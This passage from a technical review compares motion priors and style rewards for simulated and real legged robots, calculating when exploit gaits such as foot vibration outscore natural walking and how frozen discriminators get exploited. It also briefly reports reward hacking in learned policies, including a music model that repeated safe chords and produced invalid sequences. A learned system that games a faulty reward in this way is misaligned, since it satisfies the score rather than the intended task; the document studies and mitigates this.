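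The context-aware priors of Mo and colleagues learn this selection. One network converts the situation into a vector and another does the same for a piece of motion. Training brings the two vectors closer together when the policy made that movement in that situation and did better than expected. A recording's weight then grows exponentially with the similarity R between its vector and the vector for the situation c:

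weight(c, x) = exp(αR(c, x)) / average of exp(αR(c, x′)) over the dataset

Here x is the recording, x′ runs over all the recordings, and α sets how selective the weighting is. A small additional network uses these weights to adjust the discriminator's output to the situation.

With this change, AMP's return for following a path rose from 184 to 302. For reaching a target, the policy needed about 240 million simulated steps to get to 80 percent of ordinary AMP's final return, while AMP itself needed 650 million. The gains were smaller with the frozen diffusion prior, SMP, whose return for following a path rose from 252 to 268. When Mo and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights among the recordings, the policy for dribbling a ball still reached a competitive return but learned more slowly, so choosing the right recordings mainly sped up learning on that task.

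The method removes the need to label or sort the clips, but it adds several constants, including α, upper and lower limits on the weights, and the strength of the added network. It also ties the prior to the reward, because a clip gains weight when similar movements earned more than expected. If the task reward favors a bad movement, the clips closest to that movement could gain weight. A designer still has to decide how much the adjusted style score counts relative to the task reward.

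Nedelchev and colleagues changed the style target by training a network on human walking to predict the upper-body pose and features such as step length from the recent motion of the legs. The robot earns a style reward for matching the prediction. During a stumble, the target changes with the legs, so the reward does not favor an undisturbed walk. The policy fell in 4.4 percent of trials, about as often as the policy trained without a style reward, and its upper-body style error was about one-eighth of that policy's. The researchers had to choose which joints and features to predict and how to weight each one, and they kept the style weight at zero until the robot had learned to balance.

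### Trusting the task reward again

Under a strict task-first rule, style only decides between behaviors with the same task return. This amounts to giving style a weight too small to outweigh any task gain, so the designer has still chosen how to trade style against task performance. If flailing arms raise the task return by a thousandth, the rule selects flailing over a more natural motion.

A task-first rule depends on the task reward being right. In Peng and colleagues' throwing task, running to the target with the ball succeeded more often than throwing it, so a task-first rule would have kept the running, and the recorded pitch could not have corrected it. A fixed style weight can outweigh the task reward in such cases if it is high enough. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained with a hand-written task reward alone. The robot got down from a box about 50 centimeters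 high by jumping off. The jump reached the goal, so a task-first rule would not replace it with a careful climb unless the climb scored at least as well.

The success of Zheng and colleagues' method also depends on what they count as part of the task. They list 18 reward terms across the eight tasks, and 12 of them concern posture, smoothness and contact, including penalties for bouncing, tilting, high torque, abrupt actions and collisions. Protecting the task return therefore also protects many hand-written terms of the kind that motion priors were supposed to replace. If the task reward covered only speed, the same rule would do far less to keep the robot from moving badly.

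Designers can also put style first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026), which trains policies from a fixed set of recorded experience, seeks the best task return among policies that already match the desired style. Under that order, a humanoid would keep the recorded throw even though running scores better, but it would also keep a limp in the data. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) puts the task first because the demonstrations are expected to have faults. The choice depends on whether the designer has more reason to trust the recordings or the task reward, and neither training method can determine which is more trustworthy from the style and task scores alone.

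## Whether exploit gaits become unreachable

A motion prior can keep a policy away from an exploit gait by making that gait score lower than a natural one, or by steering training so that it never finds the exploit. In the A1 experiment, Escontrela and colleagues measured a natural gait and a foot-vibrating gait under the same commands, so the scores of both can be roughly calculated.

### The margin on the A1

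Their task reward for speed is exp(−|v* − v|), where v* is the commanded speed and v is the actual speed. At a command of 1.2 meters per second, the vibrating gait averaged 1.22 and the natural gait learned with AMP averaged 1.11, so the task rewards are about 0.98 and 0.91, respectively. These values leave out the turning term and assume that the speed term has a weight of 1 and that both gaits turn equally well.

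An ideal discriminator gives a style reward of 0 to a gait that never occurs in the data and 0.75 to one that matches the data exactly. With weights of 0.35 on task and 0.65 on style, the totals per step are:

Vibrating gait: 0.35 × 0.98 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.34

Natural gait: 0.35 × 0.91 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.81

For any other style weight w, the vibrating gait wins only if its small advantage on the task outweighs the natural gait's advantage on style:

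(1 − w)(0.980 − 0.914) > 0.75w

This requires a style weight below about 8 percent. The same calculation for the other measured speeds gives similar or lower thresholds.

| Commanded speed | Vibrating gait | Natural gait | Vibration wins if the style weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.34 | 0.82 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1.3% |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.34 | 0.81 | 8.1% |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.35 | 0.81 | 8.2% |

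These thresholds are probably too high. The natural gait's speeds come from a policy trained with a style weight of 0.65, and a policy trained with a lower weight would probably follow the command more closely. Choi and colleagues' style weight of 0.1 on the G1 is only slightly above the highest threshold, but their reward also included an effort penalty, which would be large for vibration.

The calculation assumes an ideal discriminator, but the A1 data do not strictly fit that assumption. The dog clips do not contain the speeds in the table, and the recorded states include the body's velocity, so an ideal discriminator would give the natural gait 0 as well. The robot learned to walk naturally anyway, presumably because a real discriminator gives partial credit for a near match.

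At 1.2 meters per second and a style weight of 0.65, the natural gait earns more total reward than the vibrating gait if its style reward is at least 0.036 higher. If the natural gait's style reward is 0.75, the vibrating gait needs about 0.71 to match its total, so the discriminator would have to score vibration almost as highly as the natural gait. The margin is much less secure if the discriminator can easily distinguish every robot movement from a dog's. Outputs of −0.96 for the natural gait and −1 for the vibrating one would give style rewards of 0.04 and 0, a difference barely above the required 0.036.

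### A commanded speed that the recordings lack

The margin shrinks when the natural gait cannot do the task. In AMP's task of moving in a given direction, Peng and colleagues used the task reward exp(−0.25(v* − v)²) and weighted the task and style rewards equally. An exploit gait that matched any target speed but earned no style reward would total 0.5. A natural gait would earn the full 0.75 for style but could not go faster than the recordings.

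| Natural gait's shortfall in speed | Its task reward | Its total | Exploit wins if the style weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0% |
| 1 m/s | 0.78 | 0.76 | 23% |
| 2 m/s | 0.37 | 0.56 | 46% |
| 3 m/s | 0.11 | 0.43 | 54% |
| 4 m/s | 0.02 | 0.38 | 57% |

At equal weights, the exploit gait earns more total reward than the fastest recorded walk once that walk falls short of the target speed by more than about 2.35 meters per second. If the fastest recorded walk is 1.5 meters per second, this happens at targets above about 3.9 meters per second. An ideal discriminator trained only on walking gives a natural run no style reward either, so it doesn't favor running over flailing at those targets.

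If the task reward cannot exceed 1, a style weight above 4/7 (about 57 percent) prevents an exploit gait from scoring highest at any target speed. But a natural walk at completely the wrong speed then also outscores every unrecorded movement at the right speed.

Peng and colleagues trained policies only on walking clips and gave them target speeds of up to 5 meters per second, where the calculation favors an exploit gait. The policies kept walking, and their average task return of 0.46 is about what a humanoid would earn by walking at 1.1 meters per second regardless of the target speed.

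The recordings may therefore have kept the policy from finding exploit gaits even where the reward no longer ruled them out. Every trial started in a recorded walking pose and ended if anything except the feet touched the ground, so the policy had little chance to discover a very different way of moving. There may also be no exploit gait that could carry this humanoid at 5 meters per second. The result covers only three training runs on one task, and a longer or more varied search might have found an exploit gait.

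### Resembling a skill without performing it

Rewards for imitating a reference motion also have degenerate solutions. Without early termination, some DeepMimic characters copied the motion while lying on the ground. When episodes did not start from states in the reference motion, one character hopped backward instead of flipping. Peng and colleagues measured four skills under these conditions, and the returns show that such failures are hard to recognize from a score.

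| Skill | Both techniques | Without reference starts | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

The hop scored only 8 percent less than the real backflip. In the paper's main results, where test trials started at random points in the clip, a real backflip scored 0.729, nearly identical to the hop's score in this table. An engineer could not tell from those two scores alone which character had flipped.

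Under the same test conditions, however, the backflip scored higher than the hop, and without early termination the three acrobatic skills scored less than half of what they scored with both techniques. The tracking reward ranked the behaviors correctly, but training got stuck at a local optimum. By contrast, the A1's task reward scored the vibrating gait higher than the natural one, so a better search would not have helped.

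The AMP character that shuffled forward instead of doing a front flip had a similar problem. Its average joint position error was 42.5 centimeters, compared with 27.8 for frame-by-frame tracking, which also performed poorly on this skill. A tracking system can end a trial when the character strays too far from the current reference frame. Peng and colleagues point out that AMP cannot use this rule because AMP does not match the character to a particular frame.

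That rule seems to account for part of the advantage of tracking. When Mu and colleagues switched it off to compare DeepMimic with AMP and SMP on equal terms, some of DeepMimic's training runs converged to poor solutions for the cartwheel and the spin kick. Its average error on the cartwheel was 24.3 centimeters, compared with 4.3 centimeters for both AMP and SMP.

The AMP character that held a pose on the ground instead of rolling did so for a different reason, which was that the discriminator lacked velocity features. Two successive poses can be used to work out a velocity, but AMP's successive states are one-thirtieth of a second apart, so a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves only 0.1 radians between them. A held joint and a moving one therefore differ by 0.1 in the discriminator's input without velocity features, and by 3 with them. To separate them equally well without velocities,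 the discriminator needs a slope 30 times as steep, which makes the gradient penalty 900 times as large.

This probably explains why adding a feature that was already implicit in the data made such a difference. SMP's features also omit joint velocities, but its model receives ten frames at once. At the same frame rate, the joint moves 0.9 radians across those frames, a change that is much easier to distinguish from a held pose.

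In each of these behaviors, the character earns some reward for resemblance without performing the skill, and none of them depends on a flaw in the simulated physics. Anyone who watches a single trial can see that the character has not rolled or flipped. Such failures waste training time, but they are less dangerous than a gait that looks acceptable in simulation and overloads a real robot.

### Forces that poses do not show

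AMP's discriminator receives no torques or contact forces, so it can detect harmful forces only when they make the movement look abnormal. It can detect the A1's vibration, for example, because the joints move abnormally fast.

For example, a robot standing on two feet can press them outward against the friction of the floor without moving. The features are the same however hard it presses, so even an ideal discriminator with unlimited data gives the same style reward. The pressing strains the motors and wastes energy, and only another part of the reward can discourage it. The problem largely disappears when the robot stands on one foot, because its exact movement then determines the torques.

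Impacts are also hard to detect. A foot that stops in 5 milliseconds hits the ground with six times the average force of a foot that stops from the same speed in 30 milliseconds. AMP's states are 33 milliseconds apart, so either landing can fit between two successive states.

Accurate movement also does not show that a robot can apply force when it needs to. A clip of someone lifting a box looks much the same whether the box is empty or full. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found that randomly varying the forces on the robot's hands during training was important for the policy to exert meaningful forces rather than only follow motions in free space.

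*ADP* (2026) tries to remove this limitation by training an adversarial prior on short windows of dynamics data, without tracking reference poses or velocities. Ordinary motion capture doesn't record forces, so force data must come from extra sensors or calculations. A designer who uses force data must also choose which dynamic quantities to compare and how to normalize them.

### Shaking, sliding and holding on

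Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that policies rewarded for resemblance still shake, slide and hit the ground too hard. *HiLo* (2025), a tracking controller for humanoids, has a special term to stop the torso from oscillating and tilting as the robot follows its reference. It also penalizes the feet:

r = −max(F/550 − 1, 0) − ‖v‖² while the foot touches the ground

Here F is the force on the ground and v is the speed of the foot. A force of 825 newtons adds a penalty of 0.5, and a foot that slides at half a meter per second adds a penalty of 0.25. The clips already show feet that land softly and stay planted, but the designers still had to specify both properties.

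*EmbodMocap* (2026) reports abnormal shaking when its simulated character touches objects and suggests that instabilities in the physics simulation may be responsible. Its tracking reward compares the position, rotation, and linear and angular velocity of every body part with the reference motion, but it also needed a penalty on changes in action to suppress the shaking. *Physics-Based Motion Tracking of Contact-Rich Interacting Characters* (2026) uses an energy penalty with a weight of 0.5 to reduce high-frequency jitter. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes separate terms for smooth actions and for keeping the standing foot from slipping.

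Systems based on a discriminator also need extra reward terms. *PhysHSI* (2025), which uses AMP to teach a humanoid to interact with objects, supplements the task and style rewards with a third part to limit joint torque and speed. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a medium AMP weight made movement less smooth than the task reward alone did on most tasks.

DeepMimic's constants show why a tracking reward can penalize shaking too little to prevent it. A tremor of 0.02 radians in each of ten joints reduces the reward by only 0.005 through the pose term. The velocity term is much more sensitive to rapid shaking, but its weight is 0.1, so it can reduce the reward by at most 0.1. If the tremor helps the character balance or match the other terms enough to gain more reward than it loses, training will keep it.

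These penalties show that the designers saw or expected a fault, but not how common it was or how badly it would have damaged a robot. Tracking also limits the size of the fault, since a robot that must stay close to its reference cannot cross a room by vibrating its feet. The remaining problems are mostly small deviations from the intended movement, although these can still wear out motors or make a robot drop what it is carrying.

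Reward terms added to fix such problems can create new exploits. *SceneBot* rewards the robot for keeping a desired contact, so that it holds objects steadily. The paper caps this reward at half a second of contact so that the robot still lets go.

### Frozen and adapting priors

When a policy finds an unnatural movement that the prior scores too highly, a discriminator that is still training learns to lower the score, while a frozen prior keeps giving it the same reward.

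Mu and colleagues' test of frozen discriminators shows how much this correction matters. The table gives the share of motion that their classifier recognized as the intended style, for five of the 12 styles and for the overall average.

| Style | AMP, still adapting | AMP, frozen | SMP, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms out like an airplane | 98.1% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Hands between the legs | 69.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
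| High knees | 98.8% | 1.2% | 99.2% |
| Skipping | 98.5% | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Zombie | 97.3% | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| Average of 12 styles | 96.2% | 20.5% | 96.2% |

For the first three styles, characters trained with the frozen discriminator reached their targets about as well as those trained with ordinary AMP, with task returns within 0.02, but they lost the style completely. An engineer who checked only the task score would have missed this loss. Mu and colleagues also found that the frozen discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policy trained, which indicates that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors.

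A finished discriminator is a poor guide for training a new policy. The ideal discriminator outputs (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy). If the first policy learned to match the recordings perfectly, this is 0 for every recorded movement, so each one earns a reward of 0.75. For a movement that neither the recordings nor the first policy contained, the formula gives 0/0, and the network can output anything. A new policy can earn more than it would by imitating the recordings if it finds an unrecorded movement that happens to score above 0.75.

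An adapting discriminator can repair such errors, but its examples of the policy's behavior are all recent. AMP's buffer of past behavior holds 100,000 samples, and each round of training adds 4,096, so the buffer covers only about the last 24 of tens of thousands of rounds. A policy could therefore abandon an exploit when the exploit's score falls and return to it much later, after the discriminator has stopped training on examples of it.

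SMP's diffusion model is also frozen, but it was exploited much less on average. It is trained on recordings with added noise, so it learns to correct movements at many distances from the data. A discriminator learns mainly to distinguish the recordings from one policy's behavior. Skipping was an exception, with an accuracy of 64.6 percent and large differences between training runs.

How SMP computes its reward also matters. When Mu and colleagues used a single random noise level, policies trained to do a backflip tended to stand still or fall backward. With three fixed but heavier noise levels, the error on a cartwheel rose from 4.3 to 17.2 centimeters, probably because heavy noise hides the details of the movement. A frozen diffusion model can therefore still reward the wrong behavior if the designer uses a poor method to compute the reward from its predictions. Pan and colleagues also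 found that more capable policies often exploit a faulty reward more, which is another reason for caution.

A prior can also keep a policy from learning useful movements that the recordings lack. Mu and colleagues trained characters to dodge a fast ball, with only clips of running as motion data. The average return was 0.28 without a prior, 0.23 with AMP and 0.73 with SMP, whose characters learned to jump and dodge. Mu and colleagues suggest that AMP's adversarial training became unstable because dodging differs so much from running. On this task, SMP's frozen prior hindered useful unrecorded movement less than AMP's prior, which adapts during training.

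Outside locomotion, a discriminator that keeps adapting has also reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a faulty reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. The model was trained with rewards for harmony and some hand-written penalties, and it learned to repeat a few safe chords. Adding a discriminator raised its diversity score from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the original music, and slightly improved the harmony.

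Wu and colleagues still needed the hand-written penalties alongside the discriminator. When they removed the penalties, the model learned to earn reward with invalid chord sequences. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed most of the problem.
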